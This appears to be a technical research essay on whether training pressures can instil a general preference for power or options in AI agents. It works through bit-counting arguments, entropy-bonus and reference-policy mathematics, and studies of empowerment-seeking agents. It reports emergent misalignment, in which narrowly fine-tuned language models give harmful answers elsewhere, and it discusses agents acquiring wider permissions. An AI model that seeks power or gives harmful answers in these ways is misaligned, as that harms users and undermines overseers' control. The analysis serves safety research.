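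(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 100 and that building a search process uses 40 of it and adds 5 in each situation. With one situation, tuning the behaviour directly gives 100, and building the search process first gives 60 + 5 = 65. With eight situations, both give 12.5 per situation. With 20, direct tuning gives 5 and the search process gives 8. A narrow task can easily contain 20 situations, or a million, so even an agent that only collects coins may learn to search, though it might use that ability only to find coins.

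Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a preference for simple programs and a preference for fast ones have opposite effects on how much an agent computes when it acts. A short program can leave a lot of the work until then, whereas training that penalises computing time tends to do the work in advance and store the results as rules of thumb. For the same reason, a time penalty favours proxies, such as the immediate drives that spare an animal from planning for its genetic legacy.

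Empowerment has a one-line formula but can take a lot of computation, whereas checking whether a coin is to the agent's left takes almost none. To apply the formula directly with five actions and ten steps, an agent would have to consider 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences. On an empty grid, it can avoid nearly all of that work by tracking the cells it can reach, of which there are at most 221. This saving disappears as objects are added. With two different movable boxes on a 10-by-10 grid, there are 970,200 ways to arrange the boxes and the agent. If actions sometimes fail, the agent also has to find the best probability distribution over sequences.

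A neural network that has to act quickly might learn "keep away from walls" as a substitute for empowerment. That rule works on a grid but doesn't apply to a computer network, so pressure for speed can replace an abstract objective with one specific to the environment. The pressure is weaker for agents that can store intermediate results and keep thinking before they act, as language models do when they reason at length. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect memory to make internal search more likely.

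### Counting the bits

An abstract objective should save bits when it is reused across enough tasks, and some invented figures show how much reuse that takes. Suppose a goal for one task takes 20 bits to specify, so n tasks take 20n bits. An abstract objective takes 60 bits but has to be specified only once. It probably isn't enough by itself, because an agent that wants options still has to learn that in a particular task it gets reward by putting the red block on the blue one. The last column allows 12 bits per task for such detail.

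| Number of tasks | A separate goal for each | Abstract objective alone | Abstract objective with 12 bits of detail per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 72 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 96 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 108 |
| 7 | 140 | 60 | 144 |
| 8 | 160 | 60 | 156 |

The abstract objective is shorter only from the fourth task on if the extra detail is left out, and only from the eighth if it is included. If the detail took 20 bits per task, the abstract objective would never be shorter.

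With a single narrow task, the abstract objective is at least 40 bits longer than the task's own goal. A learner that halved the weight it gave a hypothesis for each extra bit would favour the task's goal by a factor of at least a trillion. Real training is much less strict, and nobody knows the true figures, but learning the abstract objective from a single task saves nothing as long as it takes more bits than the task's goal. This is the main difficulty for the claim that narrow training produces abstract objectives because they are simpler.

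Having many tasks doesn't guarantee that power is easier to learn either, because task goals can share parts too. "Reach the coin", "reach the key" and "reach the door" might share 10 bits for "reach" and need only 10 more for each object. Then n tasks cost 10 + 10n bits, which is always less than 60 + 12n. If the instructions name the task, the agent could also learn to do whatever they ask, which needs no stored detail at all. That goal is as general as empowerment, and unlike empowerment it leads directly to reward.

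### What a penalty on parameters favours

Engineers train networks with a weight penalty, often the sum of the squared parameters, so how simple a goal is depends on the network rather than on the length of the goal's description in English. If the network already detects something, a small change to the parameters is enough to make the agent approach it. If the network has no such detector, training must first build one, and every parameter in it adds to the penalty. For a network that has only learned to recognise colours and edges, "many routes onward" could therefore add far more to the penalty than "red", even though it is short in words.

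How much an agent relies on a detector also depends on the strength of the detector's signal. For example, an agent's final step might multiply the signals from two detectors by weights, add them up, and go ahead if the total is 1. Near the reward, the coin detector gives a signal of 2 and a detector for open routes gives a signal of 1. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Relying on the coin alone takes a weight of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.25, and relying on open routes alone takes a weight of 1, for a penalty of 1. The penalty is lowest when the agent uses both, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, which gives 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The coin then contributes 0.8 of the total and the open routes 0.2.

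In this toy case, the agent keeps a small preference for open routes because of the penalty, even though the task didn't require it, and would still have that preference if the coin disappeared. This is a better argument for an abstract preference after narrow training than the argument from short descriptions. But it still requires the agent to already have a detector for open routes that is active when it earns its reward. If the coins are in corners, that detector gives little signal there and gets little weight. Something visible usually gives a stronger signal, and visible features guided the maze agents' choices among unfamiliar objects.

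A network trained from scratch on one game may have no internal feature that detects anything as general as control. A language model very likely has several, because it was trained on a lot of text about money, influence and escape. If narrow training ever makes an abstract objective easy to learn, it should do so in language models.

### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow data can change its behavior more generally. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a safety-trained model, after further training on insecure code, could give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored" (recounted by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues found this effect, called emergent misalignment, in three families of models, including models with only half a billion parameters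 (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*).

A very small change to a model can produce emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues did it with a single rank-1 adapter, a set of extra parameters that can alter a layer's output in only one direction. For a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, used rank-1 adapters on nine layers of a larger model. So few parameters probably make use of a general disposition that the model already represents, since it is hard to see how they could build a new one from nothing.

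The narrow solution also seems harder to learn. According to Zhang and colleagues, a further paper by Soligo's group in 2026 found that training reaches general misalignment more efficiently and more stably than misalignment confined to the training topic. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under many learning schedules, looking for a run that had learned the advice just as well but behaved better elsewhere. On their larger sets of questions, no run behaved better by more than about 4 points out of 100 than another that had learned the advice less well.

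This appears to contradict the bit-counting example, since one narrow topic was enough to favor the general solution. But that example assumed that the learner had to encode the abstract objective from scratch. Suppose instead that a model already represents "give harmful advice" and that 5 bits are enough to select it. Restricting it to financial questions might take another 10. The general version then takes 5 bits and the narrow one 15, so the general version needs fewer bits from the first task. What a model learned earlier can thus remove the main difficulty in learning an abstract objective.

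Zhang and colleagues have some direct evidence that earlier learning matters. Before any narrow fine-tuning, they recorded the network's internal activity as it read each test question. They could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how badly the fine-tuned model would later answer the questions from that activity alone. This leaves at least half of the variation unexplained, and different narrow datasets also led to different patterns of bad answers.

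Part of the effect may be forgetting. Fine-tuning can overwrite earlier safety training, and a model that has lost some of that training would answer badly on many subjects without having acquired a new aim. Zhang and colleagues made a dataset of the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum. These answers gave the model no harmful character to imitate, yet they still caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted answers did.

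If the model does pick up a general character, that character is different from an empowerment objective. A character is a way of responding, and a model can respond carelessly or spitefully in every conversation without steering towards states that leave it more options. Giving somebody bad financial advice, for example, doesn't give the model control over anything. The evaluations by Zhang and colleagues consisted of questions and answers, in which the model had nothing to gain or keep. A model could also take on a character who wants power, and act on that desire when given the chance. But the desire would then have come from the model's initial training text, and the narrow task would only have selected it.

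The selection also needs training examples that are themselves instances of the abstract trait. Each piece of insecure code is an instance of harmful help, so a general trait of harmfulness fits every example. But walking to a coin is not an instance of seeking power, so a model's existing idea of power would not help explain the reward. Software tasks in which an agent keeps succeeding by obtaining wider permissions would be closer to the insecure code, because each rewarded act would be a small gain in control.

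## What regularising the policy does to an agent's preferences

A penalty on parameters favours a goal only indirectly, when the network can represent that goal with a smaller penalty. Engineers also regularise the policy itself, and this can change which policy is best. An entropy bonus raises the value of states that leave the agent more options, even if its reward depends only on the task. A penalty for departing from a reference policy doesn't have this effect, although the two formulas look almost the same.

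### Two doors

At every step, entropy regularisation adds t times the entropy of the agent's choice to the reward, where t is the weight on entropy. Suppose action a leads to a total future value of Q(a), and the agent takes it with probability p(a). The agent then maximises

Σ p(a) Q(a) + t H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

The first part is largest if the agent always takes the best action, and the second if it chooses at random. The best compromise makes each probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/t). If Z is the sum of exp(Q(a)/t) over all the actions, then p(a) = exp(Q(a)/t)/Z, and it follows that Q(a) − t ln p(a) = t ln Z. That total is the same for every action, so it is also the average, and the value of the state is

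V = t ln Σ exp(Q(a)/t)

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) gives the same formula for continuous actions. The value of a state, including the entropy bonus, becomes part of Q for the action that leads there. The agent therefore aims for states where its later choices will have high entropy, unlike an agent that only randomises its present choice.

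Now suppose door A opens onto one route worth 1, and door B opens onto four routes worth 0.5 each. Door A leaves no further choice, so it is worth 1. Door B is worth t ln(4 exp(0.5/t)), which simplifies to 0.5 + t ln 4. An agent that maximises only reward never picks B. With the bonus, B is worth more than A when t exceeds 0.5/ln 4, or about 0.36. At t = 0.5, B is worth 1.19, and at t = 0.1 it is worth only 0.64.

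If the agent also randomises between the doors, it goes through B 60% of the time at t = 0.5 and 3% of the time at t = 0.1. At t = 0.5, it chooses B more often than A only because B has four routes behind it, each taken 15% of the time. The route behind A is still the most common single path, at 40%.

Economists use the same formula to model people who make a series of choices. Each option has a known value plus a random shock, which the person learns just before choosing. If the shocks follow a suitable distribution with spread t, the best of B's four routes is worth 0.5 + t ln 4 on average. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, point out that such a person always prefers to have an extra option, because it is another chance of a good shock. At t = 0.5, even a fifth route worth 0 would raise B's value from 1.19 to 1.24. This person values options only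 as a means to a better outcome, but chooses between the doors exactly as the agent with the entropy bonus does.

A regularised agent's preference for having more actions available can outweigh its task. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, put an agent in one corner of an n-dimensional grid and penalised it by 1 per step until it reached the opposite corner. It could move either way along each dimension, so it had 2n actions. With the entropy bonus weighted by t = 0.4, the agent took a very long time to arrive once n exceeded 6, probably because the bonus for acting at random then exceeded the penalty. In six dimensions, choosing at random among 12 actions earns a bonus of 0.4 ln 12 = 0.99 per step, just less than the penalty. In seven dimensions there are 14 actions and the bonus is 1.06, so the agent gets a higher total reward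 by wandering than by reaching the corner.

Mohammadpour and colleagues fix this by dividing the bonus by the largest entropy possible in each state. B is then worth 0.5 + t whether it has four routes or 400. The agent still gains from having a choice of routes, but the gain no longer grows with the number of routes.

### A reason not to finish

The entropy bonus stops when an episode ends, so it can discourage an agent from finishing. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, studied soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, on a chain of five positions. The agent lost 0.05 per step, and the episode ended early only if it reached the far end. With the bonus's weight fixed at 0.2, acting at random earned a bonus of about 0.14 per step. Continuing therefore brought a net gain of about 0.09 per step, and the agent hardly ever learned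 to finish. The incentive to stay active came entirely from the bonus, which engineers add to help with exploration.

For continuous actions, the direction of this incentive can depend on the units. A uniform choice over an interval 0.5 metres wide has an entropy of ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the "bonus" is a penalty at every step, and Yu and colleagues note that an agent in this position tends to end the episode too early. In centimetres, the same interval has an entropy of ln 50 = 3.9, which gives the agent a reason to continue, whereas a real preference for having options would not depend on the units.

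The effect also depends on where entropy enters the algorithm. Soft actor-critic includes it in the value estimates, so the routes behind B affect the choice of door. Other algorithms, such as A3C, use entropy only when updating the policy and not in the value estimates, so B is worth 0.5 at every t. Yu and colleagues found that leaving entropy out of the value estimates generally worked as well or better. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reported methods that still did well on Atari games with entropy switched off in both places, though the standard algorithm did not. So we can't conclude that an agent gained from having options just because its training included "entropy regularisation".

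### Four levers with one effect

Suppose a room contains four levers, all of which open the same hatch onto a route worth 0.5. The agent can pull any of them, so it earns the full bonus of t ln 4 for entropy, which measures how varied its actions are. At t = 0.5, the room is therefore worth 1.19, the same as door B. But the levers add nothing to the agent's empowerment, which measures how much difference its actions make, because they all have the same effect.

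The entropy bonus and empowerment also differ on the square grid from earlier. All five actions are available in every cell, even in the corners, where walls block some of the moves, so with no reward the entropy bonus is ln 5 everywhere. An agent maximising that bonus has no reason to leave a corner, even though it would have more empowerment away from the walls.

In an example by Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, the entropy bonus actually favours the place with less control. The agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, where it chooses again: a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1, and anything else earns −20. A positive number takes it to a bad state, where every choice earns −1. With t = 1, and ignoring a slight discount, the values are

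good state: 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61

bad state: −1 + ln 2 = −0.31

The good state has a lower value because the agent has to act precisely there, which leaves its policy with little entropy. In the bad state its actions make no difference, so it can choose them at random. Agents trained with soft actor-critic chose the bad state, while agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm that does not maximise entropy in this way, chose the good one. The good state has one bit of empowerment and the bad state has none, so an agent seeking empowerment would have chosen the good state.

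Zhang and colleagues also prove that someone could add states to any environment with continuous actions and fully control how the entropy-regularised agent chooses at a given point, without changing the truly best policy. The problem also occurs outside such specially built environments. Soft actor-critic failed to fly a quadrotor drone under realistic dynamics, where PPO succeeded.

*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) proposes rewarding the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the action. That entropy has two parts, the randomness of the world and how far the result of each action differs from the agent's average result. In a predictable world, the first part is zero, the four levers count as one action, and the bonus for them disappears. Baram and colleagues keep only the second part. Averaged over the agent's actions, this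 part is the mutual information in Klyubin's formula, for a single step and for the mixture of actions the agent actually uses. A regulariser of this kind comes much closer than the usual one to building in a preference for empowerment, but engineers would have to choose it.

### Staying close to a reference policy

The distance from a reference policy, which engineers often penalise in language models, is the average of ln(p(a)/p₀(a)), where p₀(a) is the probability that the reference gives to action a. The same steps as before lead to

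V = t ln Σ p₀(a) exp(Q(a)/t)

If the reference chooses uniformly among B's four routes, each p₀ is 1/4, which cancels the number of routes. B is then worth 0.5 at every t and never beats A. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) explains the cancellation in terms of entropy. With a uniform reference, the penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus minus the logarithm of the number of actions, and subtracting that logarithm removes exactly what extra actions would have added.

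| What training adds to the reward | Value of B | At t = 0.1 | At t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.5 + t ln 4 | 0.64 | 1.19 |
| Entropy bonus divided by its maximum | 0.5 + t | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Penalty for leaving a uniform reference | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model connects the second row to the last. It subtracts κt times the logarithm of the number of options in the menu, so B is worth 0.5 + (1 − κ) t ln 4. At κ = 0 the agent likes every addition to the menu, and at κ = 1 it wants to remove options that are worse than average. For example, suppose t = 0.5 and door B gains four dead ends, each worth 0. The entropy-regularised agent (κ = 0) then values B more, at 1.35 instead of 1.19. The agent with a uniform reference (κ = 1) values it less, at 0.31 instead of 0.50, because half of the reference's probability now falls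 on dead ends.

The value of a place therefore depends on how much probability the reference gives to good actions there. Suppose one of B's routes is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0. At t = 0.5, B is worth 0.95 if the reference takes the good route 90% of the time, 0.48 if it chooses uniformly, and 0.03 if it takes the good route only 1% of the time. The agent does best in a place where its reference already tends to take good actions, whether it has many options there or few.

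An agent can also pick up a preference for options from its reference policy. In the original example, a reference that chooses uniformly among all five complete routes goes through B 80% of the time. At t = 0.5, an agent penalised for leaving that reference goes through B 60% of the time, the same as the agent with the entropy bonus. If the reference instead picks each door half the time, the agent goes through B 27% of the time. Similarly, if an earlier language model tended to ask for wide permissions, the penalty could help preserve that habit in the trained model, though it wouldn't create it.

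Some algorithms instead limit how far each update can move the policy, a technique that Lakhani and Pienaar (2025) describe in *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives*. The reference is then the agent's previous policy, which changes as the agent learns, so it doesn't keep pulling the agent back towards where training began.

### Self-AIXI and variational empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the much bolder argument that a penalty of this kind reveals a drive for power in an ideal agent, beyond any use that power has for earning reward. The ideal agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of universal intelligence. It considers every computable environment, weighs each by how well it fits the evidence, and plans by searching all possible sequences of actions. No real computer could run it. Self-AIXI,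 a 2023 variant, replaces the exhaustive search with predictions of its own behaviour. It maintains a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, and chooses the action that looks best assuming it will follow ζ from then on.

Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI that depends on the divergence between the optimal policy, π*, and the mixture ζ. They then reinterpret this divergence as part of variational empowerment, an approximation that researchers use because exact empowerment is hard to compute. The approximation relies on a model that looks at an outcome and guesses which actions led to it. It equals the true mutual information if the guesses are perfect, and is lower if they aren't. Hayashi and Takahashi use ζ as the guessing model and π* as the true distribution, which gives

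variational empowerment = mutual information − divergence of ζ from π*

As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent has maximised variational empowerment.

But the divergence term they reinterpret is only the error of the approximation. Empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it corresponds to the other term. If the agent has learned perfectly how to act in a corridor with one exit and in a hall with four, the divergence is zero in both, but empowerment is 0 bits in the corridor and 2 bits in the hall. Reducing the divergence makes the estimate more accurate but gives the agent no reason to walk from the corridor to the hall.

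Even the remaining term may not be empowerment in the original sense, which is the largest mutual information that any mixture of actions can produce. In this derivation, the actions come from the optimal policy, which picks them to earn reward. If that policy always leaves the hall by the same exit and the world is predictable, the mutual information is 0 bits, even though empowerment is 2 bits.

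The argument also depends on the strong assumptions that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible, that the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and that it can approximate empowerment. The added term refers to the optimal policy, which the agent doesn't know. The sign of the term's weight is also inconsistent, positive in the main text and negative in part of the appendix. A positive weight would penalise actions that π* favours more than ζ does, which would steer the agent away from π*. If the weight is zero, the agent is the original Self-AIXI.

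Hayashi and Takahashi present no experiments. They argue that an agent seeking empowerment would prefer a region where it has more control to one where it has less, even when both offer the same immediate reward. That is true of an agent with an explicit empowerment bonus, but their result doesn't show that Self-AIXI has one. They also make the familiar instrumental argument that maximising reward often requires control.

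### Agents with no reward at all

If we take the reward out of the door formula, only the liking for options remains. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues build a theory of animal behaviour on this idea, which they call the maximum occupancy principle. An agent following it tries to make its future path of actions and states as varied as possible. Its value for a state is the expected total, over all future steps, of

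α × (entropy of its action) + β × (entropy of the next state, given the action)

with later steps discounted by a factor γ. In most of the simulations α is 1 and β is 0, so only the variety of actions counts. Food has no value in itself, but an agent that starves has no actions left and earns nothing more. For example, an agent that can always choose freely among nine actions, with γ = 0.99, has a value of ln 9/0.01, or about 220. A dead agent has a value of 0. The usual relation between ends and means is reversed here, since the agent eats in order to keep its options.

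The simulations, published in 2024, produced behaviour that looks surprisingly purposeful:

- In a grid of four rooms with food in each, the agent stocked up on energy and roamed through all of them. When its energy ran low, it went straight to food with little or no randomness. An agent rewarded for food stayed near one source most of the time, and a random walker died early.
- A simulated mouse teased a cat and led it around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It circled about equally often in each direction. A mouse rewarded for staying alive used the same trick, but 90% of its circles were clockwise.
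- An agent balancing a pole on a cart kept the pole swinging from side to side, as if dancing. One rewarded for survival held it nearly upright.
- A four-legged robot trained by soft actor-critic with zero reward learned to stand, walk, jump and spin. When the researchers gave it an energy supply that could run out, it walked directly to distant food and began to wander only after eating.

The weight β makes the agent value randomness it doesn't control. In one simulation, the agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly always with β = 1, when the pet's wandering counted towards the agent's own objective. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would value any other source of random movement in the same way. Under empowerment, by contrast, such randomness counts as a loss.

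Agents that maximised empowerment in the same settings were much less lively. In the four rooms, such an agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, it kept the pole near upright, where it had the most control. So an agent that likes having options might keep moving or stay in a good position, depending on which quantity it values. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that the occupancy agents look goal-directed because they plan for variety over the long term instead of maximising it at each step. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that see their surroundings only through noisy observations.

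The designers made variety the objective, so the simulations don't show that training on a task would make an agent like variety. The results also depend on using entropy itself. If we replace entropy with a penalty for leaving a reference policy and still give no reward, the agent does best by copying the reference, which incurs no penalty in any state. Every state, including being dead, then has a value of 0, so the agent has no reason to eat.

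### Whether the preference outlasts training

The formulas describe the best policy for a regularised objective, not what a trained network will do in a new place. Like the reward, the bonus affects the network only during training, and it can leave the same ambiguity as the red doors did. If every door with four routes was blue during training, "take the blue door" earned the same bonus as "take the door with more routes". Training favours the general rule only if the number of good options varies from state to state and no simpler feature varies with it.

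In familiar situations, the preference can persist after it stops serving its purpose. Suppose an engineer trains an agent at t = 0.5 and then removes the randomness, so that it always takes the action with the highest learned value. It still goes through B and collects 0.5 instead of 1, but it no longer gets any variety in return because it takes the same route every time.

Yu and colleagues saw something similar in 2022 while a robot was still in training. The two-legged robot earned a reward of up to 300 for walking to a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell. After about a million steps of training, it began doing the splits and staying there until time ran out, which let it collect the entropy bonus safely. The algorithm automatically lowered the weight on entropy, and the bonus had faded by about 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at two million. Had training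 stopped then, it would have kept the habit. It eventually stopped doing the splits, presumably because walking earned more, though this took a long time. This was one posture in one environment, so it doesn't show that the robot had come to like options in general.

The same caution applies to a reference policy. The penalty keeps a language model close to an earlier version of itself on the training prompts, but nothing enforces that closeness on other kinds of prompts. An agent could stay near a cautious reference throughout training and still depart from it when it first gets access to something valuable. Comparing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training, can help show when such a change appears.

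An experimenter could test whether a regulariser has created a general preference by training three copies of an agent on the same task: one with an entropy bonus, one with a reference penalty and one with neither. Each copy would then see what lies behind a set of new doors, whose appearance gives no clue to their value, and choose between them. If only the copy trained with the entropy bonus favours doors with more routes, the bonus is the likely cause. Some of the new doors should lead to four levers that all have the same effect. If a copy favours these doors as much as those with more routes, it has learned to value having many acceptable actions, whether or not they give it control.

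## How empowerment-seeking would show, and whether agents trained on games show it

Researchers have built agents whose explicit objective is empowerment or regularity, and how these agents behave suggests how to recognise a liking for options in a trained agent. But agents that care only about their task do some of the same things, so a behaviour is useful evidence only where the two kinds of agent would act differently.

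### What options cost

Committing to a goal rules out most of what an agent could otherwise do. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani measure this loss. They calculate empowerment as usual, but consider only mixtures of action sequences that still earn a chosen level of reward on average:

maximise I(A; S′) over p(a), provided that the average of Q(A) is at least the chosen level

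Here Q(A) is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the sequence A and then takes the best route to its goal. A weight µ on reward enforces the condition. Setting µ = 0 gives ordinary empowerment, and with a very large µ only the best routes count. The agents in these experiments plan with full knowledge of the maze, so they don't learn anything.

One maze is a 9-by-9 grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. An agent that ignores the goal has 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment, averaged over all starting cells. If it uses all of those options in its next two moves, it loses 1.78 in reward, the equivalent of nearly two steps. As µ rises, both empowerment and the loss fall towards zero. An agent that accepts only the best routes has about 0 bits in most cells and 0.4 bits in four cells where it has more than one good route.

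The agent's behaviour is most revealing at intermediate values of µ. In another maze, the shortest route to the goal runs through a narrow tunnel. At µ = 0.03 the agent stops at the entrance, at 0.04 it stops one cell further in, and at 0.17 it continues to the goal. An agent that cares only about its goal, and knows how to get through tunnels, has no reason to stop outside one. This agent maximises µ times reward plus empowerment, so it will give up roughly 1/µ steps for one unit of empowerment, which is about 33 steps at µ = 0.03 and 6 at µ = 0.17.

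Reluctance to choose between goals is weaker evidence of empowerment-seeking. Catenacci Volpi and Polani put one goal behind cells with a penalty of 1.5 per step instead of 1, and another behind cells where the agent slips sideways 20% of the time. At µ = 10.2 the agent crosses the slippery cells, as an agent maximising only reward would. At µ = 6.7 it takes the higher-penalty cells to avoid losing control. Both agents first move along a central strip from which they can still reach either goal, and they choose only when they have to. Since even the agent that makes the reward-maximising choice delays, a delay that loses no reward is little evidence of empowerment-seeking. Giving up reward to avoid randomness is stronger evidence, and also helps to distinguish a liking for control from a liking for variety.

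A further experiment tested whether this caution ever helps by moving the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. The agent that had taken a longer route around a tunnel did no worse afterwards than one that had taken the shortest route, and possibly did slightly better. These conditions favoured caution, because the goal moved in all 10,000 trials, so the agent never lost time on an unnecessary detour. If the benefit is so small even here, training on a task with a fixed goal would do little to teach an agent to be cautious.

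### How far ahead the agent looks

An agent that likes options may or may not drift to the middle of a room, depending on its planning horizon. On an empty 10-by-10 grid with the five actions from earlier, the advantage of the middle first grows with the horizon and then disappears:

| Steps ahead | Empowerment near the middle | Empowerment in a corner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.74 bits |
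| 5 | 5.88 bits | 4.39 bits | 1.49 bits |
| 9 | 6.63 bits | 5.78 bits | 0.85 bits |
| 18 | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits | 0 bits |

The agent can reach all 100 cells from anywhere in 18 steps, so it has no reason to prefer one cell to another. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) reports the same pattern in a grid with obstacles, where empowerment at 32 steps is nearly uniform. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues replace the fixed number of steps with a discount factor, which determines how far ahead control counts.

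A trained agent that shows no interest in open space might therefore still value empowerment over a long horizon. The preference would show in choices the agent can't reverse, such as whether to go through a door that locks behind it, because those choices can permanently remove options.

### Stockpiles, shelters and towers

In larger environments, agents can gain control in ways other than reaching a good position. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to maximise empowerment in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. One policy learns skills with distinguishable results. The more of these skills the agent can carry out from a state, the higher the estimate of that state's empowerment. A second policy learns to seek states with high estimates. The resulting agents gathered materials, made tools and built houses at night, when enemies appear, although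 the reward had no term for houses.

These agents collected things partly because Ji and colleagues counted only control over the agent's inventory. They left out control over health because an agent that valued it might learn a skill for making itself less healthy. Building a shelter also makes sense for an agent that only wants to survive. A more distinctive sign of empowerment-seeking would be an agent gathering materials it had no use for, because they increased the number of things it could make.

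Carrying an object can reduce an agent's empowerment. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates the empowerment of a robot arm from recordings of its movements. The estimate rises as the gripper approaches and grasps a block, but falls while the arm carries the block through the air, because the gripper has to stay closed to keep control of the block. The estimate rises again as the arm lowers and releases the block, since the arm can then either move away or pick it up again. An arm that sought empowerment might therefore stay near a block without carrying it.

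A preference for order is easier to see in behavior. In 2023 experiments, Sancaktar and colleagues gave a simulated arm six blocks, an exact simulator to plan with and a reward for regularity. Planning 30 steps ahead, the arm could stack all six. A stack was the best arrangement because the reward ignored height, so all the blocks counted as in the same place. When the reward included height, a line of blocks on the table scored as well as a stack. The researchers also placed a three-block pyramid out of the arm's reach, and in 73% of 15 trials the arm built a copy from the blocks it could reach. The reward favored copying because repeating an existing pattern makes the whole scene more regular.

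When the arm was rewarded only for regularity, it tended to arrange the blocks in a spaced line and then leave them alone for the rest of the episode. Disturbing the line would have lowered the reward, and any better arrangement was too far away for the planner to find. Leaving the blocks alone affected what the arm could do later. Using what it had learned in play, it stacked three blocks 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an arm that had sought out situations it found hard to predict. But it succeeded at throwing only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the other arm.

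If an agent trained only to fetch blocks started copying pyramids without being asked, its training task would not explain the copying. An experimenter would still have to check that the training data contained no pyramids.

### Control over other agents

How an empowerment-seeking agent affects others depends on the situation as well as on its objective. Salge and colleagues summarise work by Capdepuy on agents that share a world and each maximise their own empowerment. In some scenarios, one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense. In others, all the agents end up with high empowerment, or their strategies settle into an equilibrium like those in game theory.

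An agent could also reduce one person's control without valuing its own, simply by trying to help someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses an assistant that serves one person while a bystander shares the environment. It compares this assistant with a reference assistant, focusing on actions that reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least a fixed amount. If the assistant chooses these actions more often than the reference assistant does, the bystander's loss from them is at least that amount multiplied by the difference in frequency. Unless other changes in the assistant's behaviour make up for this loss, the bystander ends up with less control than under the reference assistant.

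### Scores computed after the fact

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) measured empowerment in agents that nobody had built to seek it. They recorded seven agents in each of three Atari games and five in a Minecraft task that involves chopping wood, 26 combinations in all. Of the seven, one did nothing, one acted at random, and one trained with PPO on the game's reward alone. The other four trained with curiosity bonuses, two with the game's reward and two without it.

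To make the calculation manageable, Matusch and colleagues reduced each screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They counted how often each action led from one reduced image to another, then computed how much information the next image gave about the action. The result measures the control an agent actually exercised in a single step.

Across the 26 combinations, empowerment had a correlation of 0.41 with task reward and 0.66 with similarity to human play. Similarity to human play was the share of all images seen by either the agent or human players that both saw. Input entropy, which measures the variety of images an agent encountered, correlated more strongly with both, at 0.54 and 0.89. Task reward had a correlation of 0.67 with similarity to human play. Cannell's claim that these drives account for human play better than reward does is therefore true of input entropy in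 this study, but not of empowerment.

The correlation with reward also depends heavily on the agent that did nothing, which scored zero for empowerment in every game and earned no reward. The third column of this table shows the correlations recalculated from the published scores without that agent. The published Minecraft rewards are rounded too coarsely for this calculation. The last two columns are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

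| Game | Correlation of empowerment with reward | Without the agent that did nothing | Empowerment of the random agent | Empowerment of the agent trained on reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Seaquest | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.00 | −0.33 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Minecraft | 0.59 | – | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Each game has too few agents for its correlation to be statistically significant, with or without the idle agent. But the correlation in Breakout changes sign when the idle agent is left out, which shows that the positive figure meant little. Much of it arose because an agent has to act to score points.

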